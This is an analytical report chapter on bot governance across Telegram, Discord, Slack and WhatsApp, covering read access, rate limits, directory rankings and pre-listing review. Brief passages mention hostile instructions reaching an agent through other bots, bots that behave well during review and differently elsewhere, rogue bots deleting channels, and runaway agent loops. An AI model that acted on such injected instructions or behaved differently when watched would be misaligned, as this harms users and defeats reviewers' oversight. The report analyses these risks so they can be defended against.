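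### Telegram's privacy mode and guest bots

Telegram limits what bots read in groups through a setting called privacy mode, which is on by default. In this mode, a bot receives system notices and messages that mention it or contain one of its commands. The developer can turn the setting off so that the bot receives everything. Unlike Discord, Telegram doesn't require a review for this, however many people the bot reaches.

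Chou and colleagues examined 1,577 Telegram bots in a dataset that ends in November 2019 and found that developers had turned privacy mode off for 718 of them (45.5%). Of these, 253 were in more than one chat and three were in over 100. Even in privacy mode, Telegram shows a bot who sent each message it receives, so the developer of a widespread bot can follow the same person from one chat to another. About 42,500 people, or 3.6% of the users in the data, had been in several chats with the same bot that had privacy mode off. The dataset covers only public channels and is too old to show what AI bots do now.

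On 7 May 2026, Telegram introduced guest bots, which reply in a chat when someone tags them by username and don't have to be added to it. According to Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*, the bot can read only the message that tags it and any replies to that message. It can't see who else is in the chat. Developers have to enable the feature for their bots.

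| | Privacy mode on | Privacy mode off | Guest bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group as a member? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it reads | Mentions, commands and system notices | All messages | The message that tags it, and replies to that message |
| Who brings it in | Whoever adds it to the group | Whoever adds it to the group | Anyone who tags it |

A guest bot suits occasional questions. Because it never joins the group, it can't keep collecting the conversation for months after everyone has forgotten about it. It has even less context than a member bot, though a user can include the background in the question. Somebody has to add a member bot to the group, but one person can decide to bring in a guest bot just by typing its name. People who reply to the tagged message may not realise that the bot receives their replies too.

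The same update widened bots' access in two ways. Bots can now answer other bots, so a hostile instruction may reach an agent from another agent as well as from a person. Users can also connect a bot to their own profile and let it answer messages for them in chats they choose, without needing agreement from the friends who write to them there.

### What users think bots can read

These differences between platforms and settings are hard to keep track of, and most users don't. *Bot Among Us*, by Chou and colleagues, surveyed people in October 2024 who had seen or used bots in group chats, and kept 374 valid responses. Each person picked a platform they used, and only 41.7% correctly identified which messages bots could access there.

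On WhatsApp and Discord, the most common mistake was to think that a bot receives only the messages it needs. A bot can keep whatever it has received, and Telegram doesn't notify it of deletions, so a developer who wanted to respect them couldn't. Many Telegram users thought that deleting a message also removed the bot's copy. People who felt well informed did no better on the question about messages than those who didn't.

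The 41.7% is an imperfect measure of how well people understand official bots. Almost two-thirds of the respondents chose WhatsApp, which had no official bots in group chats at the time. The bots there were ordinary accounts run by programs, and such accounts can read everything a person can. The researchers also wrongly told Discord users that bots on Discord can read all messages. They noticed the mistake and left those users out of their figures on privacy concerns. Among the rest, the share who said they were worried about bots' access to data rose from 64.3% to 73.2% after they learned what bots could read.

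When asked what bots should be able to read, 41.6% of respondents chose only the messages a bot needs to work, 31.1% chose only messages that mention the bot, and 14.5% chose everything. Discord's default and Telegram's privacy mode come close to limiting bots to messages that mention them. None of the platforms offered a way to limit a bot to the messages it needs, which would require judging each message by its content.

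The installer's consent is a weak safeguard because, on every platform in the study, the people who run a group can add a bot without asking the other members. Chou and colleagues recommend notifying everyone when a bot arrives, explaining what it can read, and showing users which bots will receive a message before they send it. Platforms already have the information they need to do all of this.

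### Filtering on the sender's device

*Bots can Snoop* proposes a way to give users that most popular answer. Discord, Slack and Telegram use their own servers to decide which messages a bot receives, so the companies must be able to read group messages. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a chat read it, prevents that. The messaging app LINE turns this encryption off in a group when a bot joins.

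The protocol that Chou and colleagues designed, called SnoopGuard, moves the decision to the sender's device. Each bot comes with a trigger function, a small program that takes a message and returns 1 if the bot needs it and 0 if it doesn't. For a bot that checks links for scams, the function would return 1 for any message with a web address in it. Sending a message then takes four steps:

1. The sender's device runs every bot's trigger function on the message.
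2. It encrypts the message with a new key that the human members can work out for themselves.
3. For each bot whose function returned 1, it adds a copy of the key that only that bot can unlock.
4. It sends everything to the group. The other bots can tell that there was a message, but they can't read it.

SnoopGuard also hides the sender's identity from the bot. A bot shares its keys with the group as a whole, so a message could have come from any member. If a bot needs to tell members apart, for instance to catch a spammer, they can use pseudonyms and change them later.

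SnoopGuard requires modest computation. In a group of *n* people and *m* bots, the number of cryptographic operations it needs to send a message grows in proportion to log *n* + *m*, compared with log(*n* + *m*) under Messaging Layer Security, a standard protocol that treats bots like any other member. SnoopGuard therefore gets slower with each added bot, but few groups have many. In a test with 50 people and 10 bots, the prototype delivered a message in about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

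How much a bot can read depends on its trigger function. A developer could write one that always returns 1, and her bot would read the whole conversation. The researchers suggest vetting the functions, by hand or automatically. That would be easier than vetting a back end, because developers have to register the function with the platform, where a reviewer could read it. Trigger functions would best suit bots with narrow jobs. It is hard to write a short program that recognises which messages a general-purpose assistant needs, so its developer would probably fall back on "any message that mentions me", which Discord and Telegram already offer.

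A platform that adopted SnoopGuard would also lose its own access to group messages, including those a bot posts. In one version of the protocol, it couldn't tell which bots had been able to read a message. Users would gain privacy from both the bot and the platform, but the platform would have less evidence when an agent misbehaved.

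## Rate limits and prices

Rate limits determine how often a bot may do what its permissions allow. Platforms can enforce both permissions and rate limits without seeing the bot's back end. According to Discord's *Rate Limits*, the limits are meant to prevent spam, abuse and overload. They also affect how much damage a faulty agent can do before someone stops it, and sometimes how well a sound agent can work.

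### How a rate limit works

Engineers usually picture a rate limit as a "token bucket". The tokens here are credits, not the secret keys that identify bots. The bucket holds up to *b* credits and gains *r* credits per second. Each request uses one credit, and the platform refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A bot that has been idle long enough to fill the bucket can therefore send a burst of *b* requests, but after that it can only send *r* per second.

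The bot can't spend more than the credits it started with, which are at most *b*, plus those that have arrived since, which are at most *rt* after *t* seconds. This gives the formula

requests in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves this bound and adds that *N* senders, each with its own bucket, can together send *N* times as much. A developer can therefore exceed a per-bot limit by running several bots. The 20 bots that one Telegram account may own can together send 20 times as much as one bot.

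Meta publishes both numbers for messages from a business to a single person on WhatsApp. The steady rate is one message every six seconds, and a burst can have up to 45 messages, so *r* is 1/6 and *b* is 45. If the homework bot sends a classmate 45 flashcards at once, it empties the bucket, which takes four and a half minutes to refill. The classmate can receive at most 45 + 3,600/6 = 645 messages in the first hour. Meta's rule is a little stricter than a plain bucket, because after a burst of 20 the bot must wait about two minutes before writing to that person again, even though a plain bucket would still have 25 credits.

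Other platforms reveal less. Slack's *Rate limits* gives steady rates but omits burst sizes so that developers don't build apps around numbers that may change. For Telegram, grammY's *Scaling Up IV* warns that the exact limits vary with the content of a request, the number of users and other factors that nobody outside the company fully knows. It advises sending messages as fast as possible and, when Telegram returns an error, waiting the number of seconds the error specifies. According to grammY, Telegram doesn't ban bots for hitting a limit but may ban them for ignoring the errors.

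### Current limits

The platforms' documentation gives these main limits:

| Platform | Overall speed | Within one chat | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 50 requests a second per bot | Varies by type of request | 10,000 invalid requests per 10 minutes |
| Telegram | About 30 messages a second in bulk, or 1,000 with paid broadcasts | 1 message a second, and 20 a minute in a group | None published for replies across many chats |
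| Slack | From 1 to over 100 requests a minute, depending on the type | 1 message a second, with short bursts | 30,000 notices of new events an hour per workspace |
| WhatsApp | 80 messages a second, or 1,000 after an upgrade | 1 message every 6 seconds to the same person | 250 people a day or more for messages they didn't prompt |

Discord also limits individual types of request, but it tells developers not to write those limits into their programs, because its servers send the current limit and the number of requests left with most responses. Discord's *My Bot Is Being Rate Limited* gives the example of a bot that has to welcome 200 new members. By sending four messages every tenth of a second, the bot stays under 50 a second and finishes in about five seconds. Developers of large bots can ask for a higher limit.

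Discord applies its limit on invalid requests to an internet address rather than to a bot. Requests count as invalid if, for example, the bot lacks permission or keeps ignoring a rate limit. An address that sends too many temporarily loses access to the API. Developers who use the same cheap host may share an address, so one badly written bot could cause all their bots to lose access.

WhatsApp limits how many people a business can message first each day. The limit starts at 250 people. Once it reaches 2,000, it can rise to 10,000, then 100,000, and finally become unlimited. Meta raises the limit one step within six hours if the business has sent high-quality messages and used at least half of its current limit in the past seven days. Until October 2025, each phone number had its own limit. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* describes the change to one limit shared by all of a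 business's numbers. A new business with two numbers can now message 250 people first each day, down from 500.

A business also has to use a message template to write to these people. Meta generally approves templates in advance, so an agent can't write its own opening message to a stranger. Once the person replies, the agent can answer freely.

### Buying speed on Telegram

Paid broadcasts, which Telegram (2024) introduced with version 7.11 of its Bot API, let a bot send up to 1,000 messages a second. The first 30 each second are free, and each one after that costs 0.1 Stars, Telegram's in-app currency. Telegram requires the bot to have at least 100,000 monthly users and 100,000 Stars in its balance, though grammY's guide lists the minimum balance as 10,000. Developers can cash out 1,000 Stars for about $13, so the official minimum balance is worth around $1,300.

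A news bot sending an alert to 100,000 subscribers would take 56 minutes at the free rate and 100 seconds at the paid rate. At the paid rate, 3,000 of the messages would be free and the other 97,000 would cost 9,700 Stars, or about $126. That's cheap for a business and probably for a successful scam. Senders pay only for speed, so a spammer who can wait an hour can reach the same people for free. The required number of users is a stronger barrier to new spam bots than the fee, but it also excludes small developers.

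Meta grants the equivalent upgrade automatically and at no charge. According to Meta's *Throughput*, a WhatsApp number moves from 80 to 1,000 messages a second if it belongs to a business with no daily limit, starts conversations with at least 100,000 people within 24 hours, and has at least a medium quality rating. A small business that uses the same number in the WhatsApp Business app stays at 20 messages a second.

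### Slack's change of May 2025

Slack has used a rate limit to push developers to submit their apps for review. On 29 May 2025, it restricted two API methods that fetch a channel's past messages and the replies in a thread. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), the new limit applies to apps that developers distribute commercially without approval for the Slack Marketplace, the company's app directory. These apps can call each method once a minute and get at most 15 messages per call.

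Apps in the Marketplace kept their old limits. So did internal apps, which a customer builds for its own workspace. The difference is enormous for an app that needs to read 3,000 past messages from a channel:

| | Commercial app outside the Marketplace | Internal app |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per request | 15 | 1,000 |
| Requests per minute | 1 | 50 or more |
| Requests needed | 200 | 3 |
| Time needed | 3 hours 19 minutes | Seconds |

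Slack's stated reason was that unvetted apps could use these methods to copy huge amounts of sensitive conversation, and that more powerful AI made this riskier. Copying can also bypass Slack's access controls, because people who can't enter a private channel may be able to find its messages in an app's own search index. Slack announced an alternative search interface that lets apps query messages without storing them, but only selected partners could use it at first.

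The limit makes it much harder to copy an archive. At 15 messages a minute, a million messages would take 46 days to copy, compared with 20 minutes at an internal app's rate. But the limit doesn't apply to new messages, which Slack can deliver to an app as people post them, up to 30,000 an hour. An untrustworthy app with the right permissions can still collect everything people write after it is installed.

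The limit also gives developers a strong reason to apply to the Marketplace. Listing is free, but Slack first reviews the app's security and checks whether it needs the permissions it requests. Slack's new terms made the Marketplace the only proper channel for commercial distribution. Critics suspect this was partly meant to favour Slack's own AI products. Dust, which sells AI agents to businesses, stopped importing Slack messages for new customers while it worked on getting a suitable app listed. It warned existing customers not to reinstall its app, because a new installation would get the lower limit.

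### Did the limit reach self-hosted agents?

The change caused a lasting misunderstanding about agents such as OpenClaw. Slack planned to apply the limit to existing installations of the affected commercial apps on 2 September 2025, then postponed this to 3 March 2026. In *Slack Just Throttled Your OpenClaw Agent. You Probably Haven't Noticed Yet*, Mireille (2026) reported that the limit had taken effect in March and affected most OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw Help Desk's *OpenClaw + Slack* made the same claim and blamed the limit for agents forgetting what people had said a few minutes earlier.

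Slack's current documentation contradicts this. The notice now says the new limits will not apply to existing installations, and Slack repeats this in its general guide to rate limits. The March date appears only in the older version of the notice.

A typical OpenClaw agent should have been exempt in any case. Mireille's argument depends on OpenClaw registering as an outside app, but Slack's own instructions for connecting OpenClaw have the owner create a new app in their own workspace and give its tokens to the program. OpenClaw's *Slack setup* likewise describes an installation for a single workspace. That fits Slack's description of an internal app, and Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* confirms that even internal apps created before the change keep their existing limits. Mireille's post recommends a paid service, SlackClaw, as a solution and first appeared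 on that service's website.

The exemption probably covers someone who runs OpenClaw for their own team, but it may not cover a business that sells hosted OpenClaw agents and gives customers a template for a "custom" Slack app. Slack's terms treat an app as commercially distributed if a company gives customers such a template to connect to its product.

Internal apps briefly ran into a limit by accident in 2025. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) describes a fault on 26 September that made the platform misclassify apps and refuse internal apps' requests to read conversations. The fault lasted a little over three hours. It affected every team whose agent depended on reading channel history at once, and none of them could fix it.

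### When an agent can't read enough

Mireille was apparently wrong about which agents the limit affected, but the post explains well what it does to the agents it covers. An agent asked a question may fetch the last 50 or 100 messages to find out what the team has been discussing. Under the lower limit, it gets 15 per request. Reading 60 messages takes four requests, and the last can't go out until three minutes after the first. Few people will wait that long for a chatbot, so many agents just answer from the 15 messages they have.

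That can make an agent less safe as well as less helpful. Suppose a manager writes, "Don't send the client anything until the lawyers reply," and 20 more messages follow. A colleague then asks the agent to send the client the latest draft. An agent that reads the last 50 messages can notice the manager's instruction, but one that reads only the last 15 can't. It may send the draft without checking, because nothing in those 15 messages suggests that anything is missing.

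No one appears to have measured how often this happens. Developers can reduce the risk by saving new messages as they arrive, or by fetching a channel's history before anyone asks a question. At one request a minute, an agent can collect 900 old messages in an hour. But both methods require the developer to keep a separate copy of the team's conversations, which is what Slack wanted to discourage. Developers could also have the agent ask for confirmation before important actions if it hasn't read the whole discussion.

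### Bots that answer bots

Telegram long prevented bots from seeing one another's messages, because two bots that reply automatically can answer each other forever. It dropped the general ban in the same May 2026 update that introduced guest bots, so that developers could build groups of agents that work together. For example, a coding agent can now send its work to another agent for review.

Developers have to use BotFather to turn on messaging between bots. According to Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, two bots can message each other privately only if both have the feature on. In a group, only one of them needs it on, provided that the message is a command addressed to the other bot or a direct reply to one of its messages. A bot with the feature on receives all other bots' messages in a group if it is an administrator or has privacy mode off.

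Suppose a class group contains the homework bot and a translation bot, and both receive every message. The homework bot posts that an essay is due on Friday. The translation bot replies with the same sentence in French. The homework bot treats this as a question about the essay and answers it, the translation bot translates the answer, and the loop continues with no person involved.

Telegram slows this down by limiting each bot to 20 messages a minute in a group, apart from short bursts. Together, the two bots can still post 40 messages a minute, or 19,200 over an eight-hour night. If each reply costs its developer one cent in model fees, the two developers' combined bill for the night is $192.

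The bill can also grow faster than the number of messages, because an agent often sends the earlier conversation to the model along with each new message. If it sends the whole conversation, the model has to process a hundred messages for the hundredth reply. A loop of *N* replies then requires processing *N*(*N* + 1)/2 messages in total, which is 5,050 for 100 replies and 500,500 for 1,000. Developers usually cut off the history at some point, which keeps the number of messages processed per reply from growing further but doesn't stop the loop.

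Telegram requires developers to make sure that exchanges between bots end. It recommends that a bot ignore repeated messages, limit how fast it replies (to one reply every few seconds, for instance), and stop after a maximum number of turns or amount of time. A bot must also cope with another bot that deliberately keeps replying instantly. Telegram warns that it may restrict bots that handle loops badly.

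Ignoring repeated messages works well for scripts, which tend to send the same sentence again, but less well for AI models, which can word the same empty reply in many ways. A speed limit lowers the cost per hour but doesn't end the loop. A maximum number of turns is the most important safeguard for agents. With a maximum of ten, the exchange about the essay would end in about 15 seconds.

All three safeguards belong to the back end, so Telegram can't check in advance whether a developer has included them. But it could enforce a maximum itself, because it knows which accounts are bots and can count the messages they have exchanged since a person last wrote. It already limits guest bots to one reply each time someone mentions them or replies to them.

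Shapira and colleagues documented eleven failures among their OpenClaw agents on Discord, one of which was a loop that wasted resources. OpenClaw agents can also act without anyone writing to them, since by default the program runs its agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. In the experiment, this feature was unreliable, and people still initiated most actions.

### What limits leave alone

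Rate limits work best against harm that requires many messages or requests. If a platform allows a burst of *b* requests plus *r* per second, and a moderator needs *T* seconds to notice and remove a rogue bot, the bot can make at most *b* + *rT* requests before then. On WhatsApp, a scammer with a new business account can start conversations with only 250 people a day, and would need 400 days to reach 100,000. The protection is much weaker if the scammer takes over an established account, because it has higher limits. At 80 messages a second, a business with no daily limit could send 288,000 messages in an hour.

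A few requests can also do serious damage, and in such cases a bot's permissions matter far more than its speed. Discord's general limit would allow a bot with the right permission to delete 50 channels in one second. The limit for that type of request may be lower, but even at one channel a second, the bot would delete all 50 in under a minute, before most moderators had opened the app.

The limits are also loosest for what AI agents mostly do, which is answer people. Telegram's limit of about 30 messages a second applies to bulk notifications, and grammY's guide says a bot can send 1,000 or more replies a second without trouble if they go to different chats. WhatsApp's daily limit doesn't count replies, and Discord doesn't count responses to slash commands towards a bot's limit of 50 requests a second. This makes sense for limits meant to stop spam, because someone who asks a question wants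 an answer. But rate limits can't prevent harm from a single reply, such as a wrong answer to a student who asks how many painkillers are safe to take.

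## How directories rank bots

Permissions and rate limits restrain a bot once people are using it. Directories come in earlier, because they influence which bots people choose.

### How people find bots

Many people discover a bot when someone else adds it to a group, such as a homework bot in a class chat, and never choose one from a list. On Discord, a person who sees a bot in one server can open its profile and install it in another. Discord also has an App Directory, which people can search or browse by category, and an in-app menu that shows recently used apps first, followed by collections of others. Independent directories such as Top.gg compete with both.

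In 2024, Telegram had no central directory and no algorithm for recommending bots. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 74.5% of their 32,071 bots through links that people had posted in 17,455 channels, and the other 25.5% through outside directories. Users may find bots in different proportions, because the researchers counted a bot linked in one message the same as a bot with a million users, and didn't count links in private chats.

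*From One Workspace to Every Workspace* (Ussery, 2026) explains that a Slack app for one company spreads by message or word of mouth, while any Slack user can find a Marketplace app by searching. But Slack's *Submission guidelines and requirements* exclude apps with fewer than 10 active workspaces and fewer than 20 monthly users from the Marketplace. A new app therefore has to find its first customers some other way.

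OpenAI built a similar catalogue for custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Users had made more than 3 million of them by the time it opened, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. The company now intends to retire custom GPTs on all plans and move them to plugins, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives the date for most Enterprise workspaces as 11 December 2026.

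### What a Top.gg vote counts

Top.gg ranks bots mainly by votes. According to Top.gg's *What is voting?*, a user opens a bot's page, watches an advert and clicks "Vote". Paying subscribers skip the advert. Users can vote for the same bot again after 12 hours, and votes count double at weekends, starting on Friday. Bots with more votes appear higher in the list and may reach the "Trending" section on the front page.

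Top.gg used to reset every bot's votes to zero on the first of the month so that bots couldn't keep a high rank with old votes. Since 31 January 2026, it has instead shown each bot's total votes from the last 28 days, according to *Bot Page*, a guide from the independent tracker TopStats.gg.

A user who votes at every opportunity casts 14 votes a week. The six cast from Friday to Sunday count double, so the user adds 20 votes a week to a bot's total, or 80 in 28 days. The total depends heavily on how often people come back. A game with 1,000 such users can get 80,000 votes in 28 days, while a useful tool gets 50,000 if 50,000 people install it and each vote once between Monday and Thursday.

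On 4 November 2026, the most-voted bot on Top.gg was Mudae, a game about collecting anime characters, with 2.94 million votes. If each voter had voted 80 times, fewer than 37,000 people could have cast them all, though the real number of voters is surely higher. The next two bots were Karuta, in which people collect anime cards, and OwO, in which they hunt for animals.

The bots with the most votes aren't the most widely installed. The sample data in TopStats.gg's *Rankings* cover 47,175 bots. Mudae ranks first by votes but 16th by number of servers, and Karuta second by votes but 46th by servers. A moderation bot can work in millions of servers without giving anyone a reason to visit Top.gg.

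Ranking by servers would also have a problem, because developers report that number themselves, according to Top.gg's *Bot Endpoints*, and it could be inaccurate. OwO's listing showed about 2,050 servers, or one for every 270 votes, so the server count was probably out of date or incomplete. Top.gg said in December 2025 that it was working on a way to collect server counts itself.

Votes also matter less in Top.gg's search than they used to. Top.gg's *Recap* (2025) describes a search system, introduced that April, that no longer always shows just the most-voted results. The company said it wanted to do more than react to what was already popular. It has since added a news feed that orders developers' announcements by their age and by how many hearts readers give them (*A new way to grow on Top!*).

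### Rewards for voting

Developers can encourage users to vote by rewarding them. Top.gg can notify a bot's back end of each vote, and it tells developers to use the notification to reward voters. Its help article on voting suggests doubling the reward at weekends. A bot can also check whether someone has voted recently before it unlocks a feature.

Under Top.gg's *Punishing Users for Not Voting*, developers may reserve a minority of commands for voters, but they may not lock non-voters out of most of the bot. A bot with 40 commands could apparently reserve 19 of them. Developers also may not reward people for voting for an unrelated bot or use programs to vote automatically.

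Other developers have built tools for running these rewards. *Vote Tracker*, listed on Top.gg, lets people enter giveaways by voting, earn coins for each vote and spend them in a shop. It also offers "vote parties", which reward a whole server for reaching a shared target. *Vote Manager*, also listed on Top.gg, gives voters a special role in the server and works with seven listing sites. Top.gg has also made voting easier with a command, introduced in its post *Announcements, Comparisons, and more*, that shows people inside Discord whether they can vote and directs them to the voting page.

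### Paid placement

A bot can also appear near the top without enough votes to rank there. On the same day in November, Top.gg's list of "top voted" bots began with two adverts labelled "Promoted", followed by Mudae. One advert was for a translation bot with 539 votes, though its title suggests that someone was testing the advertising system.

Top.gg originally sold these places in weekly auctions. According to Top.gg's *What's Auctions?*, advertisers bid a price per thousand views for a place on a page, such as the page for music bots. Bidding ran from Tuesday evening to Monday evening. The winners had 24 hours to pay, and their adverts then ran for a week. In late 2025 the company said it was moving to automated bidding. Its current advertising page lets buyers choose tags and search terms, so a developer can pay to appear when someone looks for a particular kind of bot.

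On the same page, Top.gg says the music bot Hydra grew from 5,000 servers to 65,000 in 20 weeks while its owner advertised regularly, and that Raid Helper, which organises group events in games, grew from 15,000 to 100,000. But Top.gg chose these examples to sell adverts, and it doesn't say how fast the bots would have grown without advertising. Hydra was new at the time and later reached about 7 million servers, so it may have been about to grow quickly anyway.

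### Signals in other catalogues

Top.gg's rival discordbotlist.com also uses votes, but over a much shorter period. According to *Implementing Voting*, its guide for developers, it ranks bots by their votes in the past 12 hours. Each user can vote once in that time, so the total is close to the number of different people voting, and one devoted fan can't add 80 votes. But a bot loses its place within half a day if its voters don't return. The guide urges developers to offer exclusive commands or in-game currency to keep them voting.

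The small directory DiscordHome is unusual in naming safety as a ranking factor. Its *Listing Review Policy* says that policy compliance can affect a listing's position, along with relevance, completeness, upkeep and review quality. Paid features can help a listing but can't override the safety rules, and DiscordHome may move an unsafe listing down instead of removing it. The policy gives no weights, so a developer can't tell how many places a listing would drop for a safety problem.

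Workplace catalogues can measure use directly. Microsoft's *Teams Store ranking parameters*, a 2024 disclosure about the app store for its workplace chat service, lists usage, engagement, quality, relevance to the audience and recent updates as ranking factors. Microsoft says the list is incomplete. OpenAI was less open about how its store ranked GPTs. A user who asked in the forum thread *GPT Store Ranking Methodology* was told that this wasn't public.

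| Catalogue | What moves a listing up | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Top.gg | Votes over 28 days, relevance in searches, payment | Rules for being listed |
| discordbotlist.com | Votes over 12 hours | Not part of the vote count |
| DiscordHome | Relevance, completeness, upkeep, reviews, paid features | Rules for being listed, and position |
| Discord's App Directory | Relevance and usage in searches, staff picks, promotion | Rules for being listed |
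| Microsoft's Teams Store | Usage, engagement, quality, relevance, newness | Not among the main factors disclosed |
| OpenAI's GPT Store | Popularity and staff picks, by an undisclosed method | Unknown |

Discord and Slack apply most of their safety conditions when deciding which apps to list, not when ranking them. Discord requires verification, and its *App Discovery Content Requirements* also restrict content such as firearms, drug use and "gambling-adjacent or addictive behavior". Slack excludes apps that delete messages in bulk, run commands on a remote server or use Slack data to train language models. Because an app either meets such a condition or doesn't, a developer who has met it gains nothing in the ranking by making the app safer. How well a directory can check its conditions depends on how it tests bots before listing them.

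### What vote rankings encourage

It is well documented that developers trade rewards for votes and that directories encourage them to. It is less certain that rankings change how developers design their bots, but the incentive is clear. A developer who wants 80 votes a month from each user has to give people a reason to come back twice a day. A card game can offer new cards every few hours. For an AI chatbot, the equivalent might be a character that users grow attached to and feel bad about neglecting. Users' frequent returns would help such a bot on Top.gg, but Discord's rules against addictive behaviour would count against it in the App Directory.

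The top three bots on Top.gg are all games about collecting things, which fits this account but doesn't prove that the ranking led to this pattern. Collecting games may be popular anyway, and people who like them may also enjoy voting.

Safety has little effect on votes because users can't see most of what makes a bot unsafe. If the homework bot secretly copied the class's messages to a stranger, its answers would be just as good and its fans would keep voting for it. A bot could even lose votes by taking precautions that annoy users, such as asking for confirmation before it deletes anything. But a bot that visibly breaks things will probably lose voters too. Counting only recent votes also lowers the rank of abandoned bots, whose developers may no longer fix security problems.

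Ranking by usage also favours bots that are already popular. When Discord tested a hand-picked list of bots in its app some years ago, a developer complained in the forum post *Rework the Bots Tab* that it promoted huge bots and made it harder for new ones to get noticed. A commenter later said Discord had removed the list because of the criticism. The same complaint applies to any search that ranks apps by number of users. This matters for safety because a small developer's more careful bot may struggle to outrank a careless one that already has more users.

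None of these directories' documents shows how many installations a higher rank brings. Good bots would attract users even from an alphabetical list, so high rank and fast growth would go together even if rank had no effect. Top.gg could measure the effect by randomly swapping the positions of similar bots for a few weeks and comparing how often people click "Invite".

### How much delisting could do

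Even without that experiment, it is possible to put a rough ceiling on a directory's power over a bot. Suppose the bot is in *N* servers and gains *g* more each month, and a share *s* of the new ones come through one directory. If the directory delists it, the bot keeps all *N* servers and loses at most *sg* new ones a month. After *t* months, it is in at least

*N* + (1 − *s*)*gt*

servers, compared with *N* + *gt* if it had stayed listed. The table shows the result after a year for three imaginary bots that each gain 500 servers a month, 30% of them through the directory.

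| Servers at the time of delisting | After a year if still listed | After a year if delisted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 16,000 | 14,200 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 106,000 | 104,200 | 1.7% |

Delisting thus hurts a new bot much more than an established one, although the established bot can do more harm. The effect on an established bot grows slowly as some servers remove it and fewer new servers add it, but the reduction never exceeds *s*.

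The real loss could be smaller, because some people who would have found the bot in the directory will find it elsewhere. It could also be larger if *s* counts only people who came straight from the directory. Suppose every five installations lead to one more, by someone who sees the bot in another server. Then 150 of the 500 new servers a month come from the directory, 250 from other sources and 100 from people who saw the bot in use. After delisting, the 250 remain but lead to only about 62 more, so the bot loses 37.5% of its growth instead of 30%. The ceiling holds only if *s* includes these indirect installations.

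The value of *s* is unclear. The 25.5% from the Telegram study can't be used for it, because that figure is a share of bots, not installations. Top.gg and Discord could estimate *s* together, since Top.gg can count clicks on its "Invite" buttons and Discord can count installations. The value must vary widely between bots. For a personal agent that talks only to its owner, *s* is zero, and a directory has no power over it. A commercial Slack app is at the other extreme, because a developer who follows Slack's rules can't sell it outside the Marketplace, even to new customers who heard of it elsewhere.

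Developers of Discord bots have more directories to choose from. If Top.gg delists a bot, its developer can still collect votes on the six other sites that Vote Manager supports.

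## Review before listing

Delisting hurts a new bot more than an established one, so a directory has the most influence over a bot before listing it. It can test the bot and refuse to list it if it breaks the rules. For most bots, though, reviewers see only what a user would see: the listing, the permissions the bot asks for and its replies.

### How Top.gg tests a bot

Volunteers review every bot that developers submit to Top.gg, in order of submission. According to Top.gg, this typically takes one to two weeks or more, depending on the queue.

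A Top.gg reviewer first reads the bot's page to check that the description is relevant and contains nothing malicious. The reviewer then invites the bot to a private Discord server and tries its commands and other features. A checklist covers whether the bot works as intended and follows Discord's terms and Top.gg's guidelines. If the bot passes, Top.gg lists it. If it fails, the developer gets a message with the reason and the reviewer's name, and can dispute the decision or resubmit the bot. Reviewers usually stop at the first violation, so a developer may learn about a second problem only after fixing the first.

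Bots join the test server with the same permissions as any member, so they can read channels, send messages and attach files. If a feature needs more, the bot must request that specific permission, and Top.gg doesn't accept requests for administrator rights. This protects the test server and encourages narrower requests. But 55% of the Top.gg bots in Edu and colleagues' 2022 data requested administrator rights. If that is still common, reviewers test many bots with far less access than those bots will have in an ordinary server.

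Reviewers can't see the bot's back end either. The back end receives each message with information about which server it came from, so a dishonest developer could make the bot behave well during the review and differently elsewhere.

### Slack's longer review

The Slack Marketplace's review is more thorough and slower. After some automated tests, Slack spends up to 10 business days on a preliminary check of the listing, the documentation and the reasons for each permission. A reviewer then installs the app and tests it, which can take up to 10 weeks. Even an app that passes at the first attempt could therefore wait 12 weeks. If the preliminary check finds a problem, the developer goes to the back of the queue after fixing it.

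According to Slack's *FAQ* (2025), its reviewers also test whether an app encrypts its connections and verifies that incoming requests come from Slack. But Slack describes this as a "moment-in-time review" and doesn't inspect the code. Developers themselves supply and vouch for the information about security and data handling that customers see on the listing.

Slack's submission guidelines set extra rules for apps that use generative AI. Developers must disclose the model, how long it keeps users' data and where that data is stored, and must warn users that the app can make mistakes. An app may not let AI make decisions with legal, medical or similarly serious effects unless a person reviews them. Apps that can read large amounts of a workspace's data, or add themselves to private conversations, get a stricter review. A reviewer can easily check the warning and the requested permissions,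 but has to take the developer's word for which model the app uses.

| | Top.gg | Slack Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Volunteers | Slack's Marketplace team |
| Wait | 1 to 2 weeks or more | Up to 10 business days, then up to 10 weeks |
| What they test | Listing, commands, compliance with rules | Listing, features, need for permissions, security of connections |
| Do they read the code? | Not part of the procedure | No |
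| Safeguard after approval | Users can report a bot | Slack reviews changes to the app's settings and audits apps |

### What a short test can miss

A few good answers are weak evidence that an AI model is reliable. Unlike a script, which will probably handle a command correctly again if it has done so once, a model may answer the same question well a hundred times and badly the next.

Suppose a bot gives a harmful answer with probability *p* in each exchange, independently of the others, and the reviewer always recognises one. The chance that *n* exchanges all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching the problem is

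1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Harmful answers | Chance of catching one in 10 exchanges | Chance in 50 exchanges | Exchanges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

If a bot has a rare problem that appears in a fraction *p* of exchanges, a reviewer needs about 3/*p* exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A volunteer might manage 50 exchanges, but not the 3,000 needed for a problem that appears once in 1,000. If all 50 go well, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the bot fails less than about 6% of the time.

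Users will soon find failures that the reviewer missed. A bot that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand exchanges and handles 10,000 exchanges a day will give about ten harmful answers on its first day in the directory.

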